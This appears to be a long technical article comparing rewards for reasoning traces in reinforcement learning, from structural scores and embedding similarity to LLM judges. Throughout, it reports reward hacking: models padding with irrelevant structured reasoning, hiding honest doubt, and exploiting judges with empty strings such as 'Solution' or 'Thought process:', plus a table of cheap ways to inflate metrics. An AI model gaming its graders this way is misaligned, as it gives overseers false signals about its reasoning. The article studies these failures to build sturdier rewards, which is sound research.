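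The formula doesn't measure whether a warrant is true, so a trace with a false warrant can score a perfect 1. One example is "Anything that lives in water is a fish. So a whale is a fish. That conclusion is clearly right." If the classifier labels these sentences as a warrant, a claim and an evaluation, every sentence is valid and both transitions are good.

Kim and Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with rewards for correct answers and for length, with and without TRACE.

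| Training | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.8% | 55.8% |
| Correctness and length | 77.9% | 57.9% |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.7% | 59.9% |

The gain of nearly seven points in maths is large for an auxiliary reward. The comparison is fairer than most because both trained models were equally encouraged to write at length. Still, the paper reports only one result per setting, and better accuracy doesn't show that people found the arguments easier to follow.

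The results were much worse without the other rewards. With TRACE alone, the model's traces shrank to a single claim, a little evidence and no hedging. Adding the length reward produced longer, well-structured traces that were factually irrelevant to the question. The reasoning became relevant again only when the reward for correct answers was also added. The structural score was useful as a supplement, but the model could satisfy it completely with irrelevant reasoning.

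TRACE also discourages expressions of doubt by giving plain claims full marks for validity and hedged claims half. Kim and Yang report that traces with high scores tend to come with correct answers, so hedging may often be a sign that the answer is wrong. But a model that is unsure can raise its score by hiding its doubt, which would make the trace smoother to read but less useful to a monitor.

### Choosing measures that are harder to inflate

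Developers can try to anticipate these problems before training. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve abductive reasoning, or finding the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. It rates seven measures of a reasoning trace on how widely each applies and how easily a model could raise it by changing only its style. The table covers the four that the paper discusses most directly.

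| Measure | What it counts | A cheap way to raise it | Rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Explicit self-corrections | Make a mistake on purpose, then correct it | Higher |
| Uncertainty markers | Words such as "probably" and "might" | Hedge every sentence | Higher |
| Evidence coverage | Share of details in the prompt that the trace ties to its conclusion | Add a stock sentence about each detail | Lower |
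| Directionality | Whether the trace reasons from evidence to explanation | Open with "Given these observations" | Lower |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they didn't test them by training a model on each measure. Their reasoning is plausible, since a model can add backtracking and hedging to any trace but needs at least some relevant content to tie a specific detail to a conclusion. The lower-risk measures could also be gamed. The scoring instructions for directionality give "Given these observations..." as an example of the language that marks a top-scoring trace, and a model could learn to insert that phrase.

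Salimi and colleagues chose to reward evidence coverage and directionality, both scored by a language model, and gave each the same weight as a correct answer. Across four models and 11 new tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points over rewarding correct answers alone. In the model whose traces they studied, evidence coverage rose from 33% to 53%, measured with a different language model from the one used for the reward.

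Backtracking and uncertainty markers also became more common, although nothing rewarded them. They can therefore be signs of better reasoning and still be poor targets for a reward. TRACE scores hedged claims lower, which has the opposite effect from rewarding hedging, but neither method checks whether the uncertainty is justified.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

An embedding reward tries to solve the paraphrase problem directly. A small neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The reward is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

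cos(**g**, **r**) = (**g** · **r**) / (|**g**| × |**r**|)

Here **g** is the vector for the generated text and **r** is the vector for the reference. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a good encoder, "this catalyst reduces the barrier to reaction" should have a vector close to that of the enzyme sentence, even though the two share almost no words.

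In practice, nearly all explanations of the same kind of question look somewhat alike to an encoder, so raw cosines bunch together at the high end. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) deals with this by setting a threshold *τ*, based on the similarity the model reaches after initial fine-tuning. Anything at or below the threshold earns 0, and the rest is stretched to fill the range up to 1:

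*R* = (cos(**g**, **r**) − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

With a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.7 becomes a reward of 0.25 and a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, use a baseline instead. They trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, using tutors' explanations as references. Their reward is

*R* = 4 × (cos(**g**, **r**) − cos(**g**, **m**))

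where **m** is the average vector of a random set of texts from the dataset. The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. Suppose a specific explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference and 0.65 with the average text. It earns 4 × 0.20 = 0.8. A generic explanation with cosines of 0.80 and 0.75 earns only 0.2, although it is nearly as close to the reference. The baseline therefore discourages text that would fit almost any question.

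Pappone and colleagues see this reward as a compromise between ROUGE, which they think encourages models to memorize key terms, and LLM judges, which are slower and more expensive. They acknowledge that the reward depends on the quality of the encoder and the reference explanations, and that a model might still game it. A correct explanation could also score poorly if it uses a different method from the tutor's.

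More seriously, an encoder may recognize a text's topic without registering its logic. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several ways of detecting when two partial reasoning traces were too similar to be worth continuing separately. Embeddings performed worst, behind simple comparisons of the words. The researchers think this is because developers usually train encoders to separate topics, not to pick up fine logical differences. This was a test of pruning, so it doesn't show how an embedding reward would affect training. But "raises" and "lowers" appear in sentences about the same topic, so an encoder could easily place the true and false claims about the enzyme close together.

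Pappone and colleagues report that their reward improves the "faithfulness" of explanations, but they don't use the word to mean that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Their reward only compares the model's explanation with a tutor's, and their evaluation only uses other language models to judge which explanation is better. The model also writes a separate reasoning trace, which earns a reward as long as it isn't empty.

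## How does an LLM judge score reasoning, and how can it be gamed?

An LLM-judge reward uses a language model, the judge, to rate each rollout. Because the judge reads whole sentences, it can usually tell that "raises" and "lowers" have opposite meanings, while an encoder may place them close together. It can also detect a missing step or an irrelevant remark, which a word count cannot. But some judges give nearly every trace the same high rating, and some accept text that contains no reasoning.

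### From a trace to a score

The developer first decides what to give the judge. The judge needs the reasoning trace and usually the problem, and it may also get the correct answer or a reference solution. A judge given the answer can check the conclusion more easily, but it may then give a clear trace a lower score just because the conclusion is wrong.

The judge also needs instructions. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set for maths problems. The judge scores a trace from 0 to 10 on five criteria: whether it interprets the problem correctly, the method is suitable, the steps connect, the calculations are correct, and the reasoning supports the answer without unjustified jumps. It then gives an overall score, a label from "strong" to "bad" and a short reason, in a fixed format that a program can read. The instructions also state that a trace can deserve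 a low score even if its answer is right.

That rubric mostly measures the quality of the reasoning. A rubric for legibility would measure only whether a reader can follow the trace. Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:40 pm and travels 150 km at 60 km/h. It writes: "Let *t* be the travel time. Trains are often late in winter. *t* = 150 / 60. So the train arrives at 5:10 pm." A judge could score this trace as follows.

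| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step follows, with no missing calculation | 4 | False | The trace never says that the journey takes 2.5 hours |
| Each symbol has a stated meaning | 2 | True | The trace defines *t* |
| Every sentence helps solve the problem | 2 | False | Winter delays are irrelevant |
| The trace stays in one language | 2 | True | It is all in English |
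| The trace contradicts itself without a correction | −3 | False | There is no contradiction |

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, turn verdicts like these into one number:

score = sum of the weights of all true criteria / sum of the positive weights

The train trace scores (2 + 2) / 10 = 0.4, although its answer is correct and would earn the full outcome reward. If it also contradicted itself, it would score (2 + 2 − 3) / 10 = 0.1.

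A judge can instead give a single overall score, which takes fewer calls, but the judge then determines how much each fault counts. Scoring each criterion separately also shows what went wrong. Han and colleagues had a judge rate a large set of maths traces, most of which contained planted errors. About 75% of the traces got good or strong marks for understanding the problem, but 84% got low marks for supporting the answer.

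### Relevance and missing steps

A program could check whether the train trace stays in English, but it would struggle to notice the missing travel time because it would need to know what the trace should contain.

The faults a judge catches also depend on its instructions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions and to say "I don't know" when unsure. Their judge of reasoning quality is given the question, the correct answer, the reasoning and some graded examples. It gives 1 if the reasoning offers precise and relevant information, and 0 if the reasoning is vague, unrelated or doesn't address the question. The train trace might lose its mark for the remark about winter, but the missing arithmetic could easily pass because the instructions don't mention skipped steps. Han and colleagues' criterion about unsupported jumps directly covers such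 omissions.

Before training, the judge gave traces with correct answers an average score of 92% and those with wrong answers 12.1%. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy and good reasoning go together. That may be true, but the score may partly measure correctness a second time, because the judge was shown the correct answer and instructed to assess whether the reasoning helps to answer the question correctly.

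Traces that ended in "I don't know" scored 0%. Some may have explained clearly why the available documents did not settle the question, which a reader would find useful. A model trained on this score has no incentive to write such an explanation.

Judges are also useful for checking final answers because they can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording. When Wei and colleagues replaced their answer judge with a rule-based checker, the model learned to abstain on most questions, and its measured accuracy fell to about zero.

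### Turning the score into a reward

Wei and colleagues tried three ways to combine the reasoning score *s*, which is 0 or 1, with an outcome reward *o*. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

- Multiplicative: *R* = *o* × (1 + *s*)
- Additive: *R* = *o* + 0.5 × *s*
- Conditional: *R* = *s* if the answer is correct, and *R* = *o* otherwise

| Answer and reasoning | Multiplicative | Additive | Conditional |
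|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good reasoning | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, poor reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know", good reasoning | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "I don't know", poor reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, good reasoning | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, poor reasoning | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The multiplicative version oddly doubles the penalty for a wrong answer when the reasoning is precise and relevant. Under the conditional version, a correct answer with poor reasoning earns no more than "I don't know".

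Training on the outcome reward alone raised the average reasoning score from 50.2% to 56.6%. The additive version raised it to 59.1%, but truthfulness, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, fell from 37.2% to 36.1%. The other two versions produced lower reasoning scores than the outcome reward alone. These differences are small, but they show that adding a judge's score to the reward doesn't guarantee a higher score from that judge.

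All three versions give the whole rollout one reward. Zhang and colleagues try to divide the credit among its tokens. For each criterion that the judge marks as true, they calculate how strongly each token influenced the verdict, using the gradient of the verdict's probability with respect to the token's numerical representation. They convert these influences into shares that add up to 1 and divide the reward accordingly, so a sentence that accounts for 70% of the influence gets 70% of the reward.

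This makes the feedback more precise, but assigns it to whatever text influenced the judge. If a confident heading swayed the verdict, the heading gets much of the reward.

### When every trace gets top marks

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so a judge that gives every rollout the same score provides no training signal. For example, if the judge score is simply added to the other rewards and every rollout gets 0.9, every total rises by the same amount, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

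Han and colleagues prove a similar result for a more complicated reward. In their system, called TraceLift, one model writes the reasoning and a second, frozen model uses it to produce the answer. The reward is

*R* = 0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × *s* × *u*

Here *x* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the judge's score for the reasoning. The uplift *u* is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate, compared with giving it no reasoning.

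Let *q* be the success rate with the reasoning and *q*₀ the rate without it, so that *u* = *q* − *q*₀. If the judge gives every rollout the same score *c*, the average reward is

0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × *c* × (*q* − *q*₀) = 0.5 × (1 + *c*) × *q* − 0.5 × *c* × *q*₀

For a given problem, only *q* differs between rollouts. The judge's score scales and shifts the rewards but can't change their order, and GRPO's normalization then removes both effects.

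Suppose three traces give success rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the success rate without reasoning is 0.4. If the judge gives all three the top score of 1, their average rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If it scores all three 0.5, the average rewards are 0.5, 0.275 and 0.05. The advantages computed from these averages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both cases.

Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge reasoning about coding problems with a five-part rubric. It gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged traces, or 95.5%. If the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only perfect scores (0.955⁸ ≈ 0.69). The model trained with these scores did slightly worse than one trained only on whether the code passed its tests. Splitting the rubric into criteria did not stop scores from clustering at the maximum, though a stronger judge might have spread its scores more widely.

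Near-saturation can be worse than complete saturation. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, and the judge scores seven of them 1 and the other 0.9. Under plain addition, ordinary GRPO gives the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65, whatever the weight on the judge's score. This is useful if the 0.9 reflects a real gap in the reasoning, but if it is random variation in the judge's ratings, training strongly discourages a good trace.

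### Training a scorer on damaged traces

Han and colleagues replaced the prompted judge with a scorer trained to tell good traces from slightly worse ones. They started with 3,000 grade-school maths problems and 3,000 coding problems, each with a good reference trace. A language model then made several damaged copies of each trace by changing the wording in only a few places.

For maths, the seven kinds of damage included arithmetic slips, wrong operations, mixed-up units, dropped cases and unsupported jumps. The model had instructions to carry each error through the later calculations so the damaged trace still looked consistent. An LLM judge rated every trace with the rubric, and the scorer learned to predict those ratings.

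The scorer also learned from comparisons. For a reference trace with score *s*₊ and a damaged copy with score *s*₋, part of the training loss was

loss = −log *σ*(*s*₊ − *s*₋)

where *σ* is the sigmoid function. If the reference scores 0.9 and the damaged copy 0.3, the loss is 0.44. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.04, so training pushes the two apart in the right direction. This suits GRPO, which also compares traces for the same problem.

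On 299 maths problems kept out of training, the scorer ranked the reference trace above a damaged copy in 99.2% of comparisons. References averaged 0.93 and damaged traces 0.27. The scorer caught unsupported jumps 99.3% of the time and did worst on arithmetic slips, at 97.8%. It received only the problem and the reasoning, so it could not simply check the answer.

These figures are impressive, but the same editing procedure produced the damaged traces in both the training and test sets. A model in training can make mistakes that this procedure never produced. The scorer might also have learned to recognize the procedure's edits.

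A scorer can separate traces well without improving the model. When Han and colleagues added its score directly to the outcome reward, without multiplying it by uplift, coding results were slightly worse than with the outcome reward alone.

### Normalizing the judge's score separately

Liu and colleagues' method from the tool-calling experiment normalizes each reward before weighting and adding them, which would keep the judge's weight *w* meaningful when every answer is correct. But the method can do harm when the judge gives nearly every rollout the top score. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and four of eight rollouts are correct. The judge gives one of the correct rollouts 0.9 and the other seven rollouts 1.

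| Rollouts | Judge's score | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 1 | +1.02 | +1.19 |
| One correct | 0.9 | +0.92 | −0.32 |
| Four wrong | 1 | −1.00 | −0.81 |

When the rewards are added first, the lower rating barely matters because correctness dominates. Normalizing them separately gives a narrow spread of ratings as much influence as a wide one, so a difference of 0.1 can make training discourage a correct rollout. A smaller weight helps: at *w* = 0.1, the same rollout would get +0.74. Separate normalization therefore works best when the developer already knows that small differences in the judge's scores are meaningful.

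Another option is to leave out some groups. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop examples that are so easy or so hard that their rollouts all have zero advantage. Applying this filter to correctness before adding the judge's score would remove the groups in which the judge's score alone determines what the model learns. However, the model would then get no training in clear writing on questions it always gets right.

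### Words that judges accept as answers

Judges can make much cruder errors than a noisy score of 0.9. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. The model being trained began to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

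They then tested ten such strings, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of questions. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge should always reject them.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
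| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Every judge in the table was checking answers against a reference, which is easier than rating legibility, and this makes the result more worrying. A reference answer alone therefore doesn't protect a judge from being gamed.

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion were fooled more often. This may be because a more capable judge solves the problem itself, then compares its own answer with the reference instead of the answer in the response.

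Removing the question from the judge's prompt gave results that fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0%. On a more general set of reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. This defence is also little use for judging reasoning, because a judge needs the question to assess whether a step is relevant.

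Another defence is to have the judge reason first, repeat the judgment five times and take a majority vote. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. The majority can still be wrong because one model can make the same mistake each time.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually only announces what the solution will do, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them together with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted the test strings 0.1% of the time on average, and it still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But there is no obvious limit to the number of such strings. GPT-4o also accepted "mental process", a phrase chosen for its similarity to "Thought process:", on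 16.1% of GSM8K problems.

### Which loophole a model finds

A flaw in the judge matters for training only if the model stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure this risk with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The model should find the first pattern sooner, although the judge is weaker against the second.

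They tested this in 36 GRPO runs with a small Qwen model and seven judges. In 33 of the runs, they first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 known patterns at different rates. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. It exploited the pattern that the judge accepted most often first in only six of the 12.

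The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Before fine-tuning, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so this small model would rarely have produced them. These results make the collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment look less inevitable, though a larger model, or one trained for longer, has more chances to find a flaw.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When the model can't solve a problem, a response that exploits the judge may be the only one accepted. In a group of eight rollouts, a single accepted response gets an advantage of about +2.5, while each of six accepted responses gets about +0.5.

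More accurate judges were not always safer. One judge marked 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but the model in training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from marked 93.3% correctly and was exploited in one of three. Some judges had few flaws to exploit. xVerify, a specialist judge with half a billion parameters, accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model in training never learned to game it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 general-purpose model, accepted essentially one string.

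In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one known trick, and each time the model exploited another. In some runs, the model later switched from its first trick to one that the judge accepted even more often. A developer who updates a judge during training would therefore need to keep checking what the model writes, instead of testing the judge once against a fixed list of tricks.

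### Length, confidence and claims of compliance

Subtler tricks leave the reasoning in place and change how it looks. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how appearance can sway a judge. A user asked for adverts for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One set of adverts never named the app and broke the limit. The other had the heading "Under 100 Characters", clear labels and emojis.

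The smaller judge, o3-mini, chose the second set because of its heading, labels and emojis. It didn't count the characters, and its reasons matched none of the four that a human expert gave. OpenAI's larger o3 also chose the second set, but it checked the length, identified the missing name and matched three of the expert's reasons. The two judges would have scored the same on a test of their verdicts alone.

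The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons that people gave. A judge that relies on a model's claim of compliance is easy to game. In a reasoning trace, such a claim might be "I have checked this step carefully", with no check shown.

Wang and colleagues respond by training the judge on its reasons as well as its verdict. The judge's reward is zero if its verdict is wrong. Otherwise, the reward depends on how many of the human reasons it matches and how early it lists them. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, its reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so the judge can't get credit for all four with one vague criticism. The method raised the share of matching reasons from 25% to 37%.

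A rubric can help by having the judge score the specific property being rewarded instead of its general impression. Using a program instead of the judge to check anything countable, such as a character limit, helps even more. The exact wording of the prompt also matters. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, the model gamed one classifier prompt but not another.

Confidence is harder to deal with, because honest doubt contains information about possible errors. In one training game, a model builds a chain of words such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, where each adjacent pair must come from a familiar phrase ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). The model then criticizes its own links, and an LLM grader reads the criticism before deciding whether to accept them. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the model can earn more reward by insisting that every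 link is sound. Researchers deliberately built this flaw into the game, and models trained on it learned to exploit it.

A judge that rates a whole trace can give a model an incentive to hide its doubts, just as TRACE does by scoring hedged claims lower. Hiding the self-criticism from the judge would remove the penalty for honesty, but then the reward wouldn't encourage the model to criticize itself well.

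The evidence on length is mixed. One company's reward model favored long reasoning, and its language model learned to exploit that. But some of Han and colleagues' damaged traces were full of generic filler and averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the references, and the judge gave them an average of only 0.29 out of 1. A judge does not necessarily favor length when its rubric asks whether the reasoning supports the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, responses got shorter, so watching for growing length would have missed the collapse.

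### Errors the judge shares with the model

A model can also gain reward for an error that the judge misses, even if nothing in the text looks like a trick. The jury that accepted a false claim about null characters in Li and colleagues' code analysis would have rewarded that claim in training, making the model more likely to repeat it.

The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the model have the same origin. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, because language models are often better at evaluating text than at writing it. This requires no stronger model and keeps the standard stable, but the judge has the same factual errors as the starting model. A larger outside grader also scored their method above simpler training, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from learning what the original judge rewards.

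Wei and colleagues made a similar check by scoring their trained model's answers with three judges from different companies. Its truthfulness ranged from 35.6% to 39.7%, well ahead of the other methods with every judge. A large gain with only one judge would have been a warning sign.

Using several judges in the reward helps only if they make different mistakes. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" for 90.5% of problems, and Llama 3 70B accepted it for 82.2%. Both judges must have been wrong on at least 72.7% of the problems, although different companies trained them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the word for only 5.9% of problems, so a panel that required all three to agree would accept it for at most 5.9%. Such a panel would also reject any good trace that even one judge wrongly rejected.

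## Which reward wins when they are compared directly, and at what cost?

No kind of reward wins every direct comparison. In an experiment on written explanations, an embedding reward beat both word overlap and an LLM judge. LLM judges did better in other studies, and sometimes the reward that produced the most correct answers also produced the worst reasoning. The rewards differ more clearly in how much compute they need. Scoring every rollout with a judge can take billions of tokens, while a format or length check needs almost no compute.

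### Embeddings, word overlap and a judge

Pappone and colleagues compared three rewards for training a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 and adapted to Italian. They continued its pretraining on about 4 million tokens of textbooks and lecture notes, then fine-tuned it on exam questions with tutors' explanations. Finally, they ran GRPO for 1,000 steps, with six rollouts per prompt.

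The total reward was an unweighted sum of four parts:

- the embedding similarity between the model's explanation and the tutor's, scaled to roughly 0 to 1
- 1 point for the correct answer
- 1 point for putting the explanation and answer in the required tags
- a reward for a reasoning block that wasn't empty

The comparison runs replaced the first part of the reward, embedding similarity, with ROUGE-L or an LLM judge's score. Another run used both embedding similarity and ROUGE-L. In the embedding and ROUGE-L runs, this part of the reward scored only the explanation, so the content of the reasoning trace didn't affect it.

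Three other language models then compared explanations in pairs, without knowing which version had written them. They chose the better one for its logic, clarity, completeness and focus, or declared a tie. The results became Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *d* points above another has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a tie counting as half a win.

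| Training | Elo rating | Expected win rate of the embedding version against it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554.4 | not applicable |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO with an LLM judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 62% |

The embedding and ROUGE-L versions have modest advantages over the judge version. The embedding version is rated 73.8 points higher, so it should win about 60% of their comparisons. ROUGE-L is rated 26.5 points higher, so it should win about 54%. The judge version also did no better than the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, and its ratings varied more than the embedding version's.

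Accuracy was nearly identical with all three rewards, at 0.581 for the embedding reward and 0.580 for each of the other two. Any benefit from the embedding reward was therefore in how well the model explained its answers.

Even that conclusion depends on language models' preferences, because no people rated the explanations, and the experiment didn't measure faithfulness.

The result is also weak evidence against LLM judges in general. The paper doesn't name the judge that supplied the reward or give the scale of its scores. In an unweighted sum, a judge whose scores barely vary has little influence compared with the correctness reward. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that reward components with different ranges can affect the total unevenly. A different judge, or the same judge with rescaled scores, might have done better.

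### When people disagree with the ratings

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards using ratings from GPT-4 and people. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO to answer open-ended questions and follow general instructions. Each reward scored the whole response.

Two of the rewards were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens instead of one vector per text. The third was a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The fourth, PrefBERT, is a 150-million-parameter network trained on about 19,000 rated examples to score a response against a reference.

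| Reward | GPT-4's rating (1 to 5) | Human rating (1 to 5) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| 3-billion-parameter reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the versions trained with the reward model and PrefBERT about equally, but people much preferred the PrefBERT version. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and by step 60 the model trained with it was already writing up to the length limit. GPT-4 seems to have rated long responses higher too, but people found them verbose.

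The human ratings came from four of the researchers, who didn't know which model had written each response. PrefBERT's reported average of 3.36 can't be right, because it is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Its lead over the other rewards is probably larger than reported.

This matters for the Italian experiment, where language models did all the rating. Pappone and colleagues don't report how long the explanations were, so some of the embedding version's advantage may have come from length.

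The embedding-based reward did little in this experiment, and in another it did clearly worse than an LLM judge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, and chooses the pairs with either BERTScore or an LLM judge. With BERTScore, the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the source's gist and detail than before training. With the judge, they preserved substantially more of both, although their BERTScore fell. This task is very different from explaining exam answers, and the training pairs may have differed between runs, but the result makes it hard to defend ranking embedding-based rewards above judges in general.

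### The choice of judge

"LLM judge" covers many different rewards, since training with two judges given the same instructions can produce quite different models. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, which all scored responses using the same rubrics. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 0.257 before training. The best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst.

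The trained model's score also depended on how long its responses could be. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 0.322 when it could write at length. On a smaller set of questions with responses cut off at about 1,000 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, and 97% of its responses reached the cutoff. A reader with limited time might reasonably prefer the untrained model.

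With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the same shortened test rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

Averaging two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307, worse than the better judge alone (0.338) but better than the other (0.296). The result rose to 0.347 after excluding the roughly 5% of rollouts on which they disagreed most. The best result, 0.364, came from another pair of judges, with the same filter and more weight on the more certain rating. Using two judges takes twice as many judge calls as using one.

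### Rewarding steps instead of answers

The experiments so far scored explanations or whole responses. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded individual reasoning steps. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. A program compared the calculation in each of the model's steps with those in the solution:

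*R*_process = matching steps / all steps

A penalty applied if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution had. The mixed rewards were weighted averages of the step and outcome rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the solution | Average deviation in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |
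| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not given | not given | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given | not given | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, ten points above rewarding only the answer, but it also gave the worst traces. Only 22% were valid, meaning free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, and their lengths differed most from those of the worked solutions. Palandye and colleagues' results contradict their abstract, which says this reward improved step validity and brought traces closer to the right length.

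The models trained on steps alone sometimes repeated steps or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it. The reward formula may encourage repetition. Suppose the worked solution has four steps, and the model writes two correct steps and two wrong ones. Its reward is 2/4 = 0.5. If it writes the two correct steps again, and the program counts the copies as matches, the reward rises to 4/6 = 0.67. The length penalty wouldn't apply, because six steps is exactly 1.5 times the length of the worked solution.

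Giving the answer a weight of only 10% avoided most of this damage and lowered accuracy by less than three points. That seems the better choice if people will read the traces. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the measures of trace quality cover only 45 problems, so 22% is 10 valid traces. The mixture with 10% on steps did worse than rewarding answers alone, but that result is also too weak to support a firm conclusion.

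*Rubric as Reward* reports a similar conflict in logic problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under five reward conditions. Their rubric had five criteria. A program could check three of them: whether the answer was correct, whether each reasoning step was valid (checked with the logic solver Z3), and whether the format was right. The other two, whether the reasoning used the premises and whether it was complete, required judgement.

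Rewarding the checkable criteria separately gave the highest accuracy, 51.8% on 166 hard problems. That is 6.6 points above the baseline, but only about 11 more correct answers. Separate rewards also did better than a single score combining the same checks. But training tended to improve the checkable criteria while making the other two criteria worse, which the researchers call an "optimization tax". Models with almost the same accuracy differed substantially in the quality of their reasoning.

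*Logic-Verified GRPO* used the same starting model and gave partial credit for each step that Z3 found valid. Both versions of GRPO it tested raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but the partial credit mainly improved calibration, or how well the model's confidence matched how often it was right.

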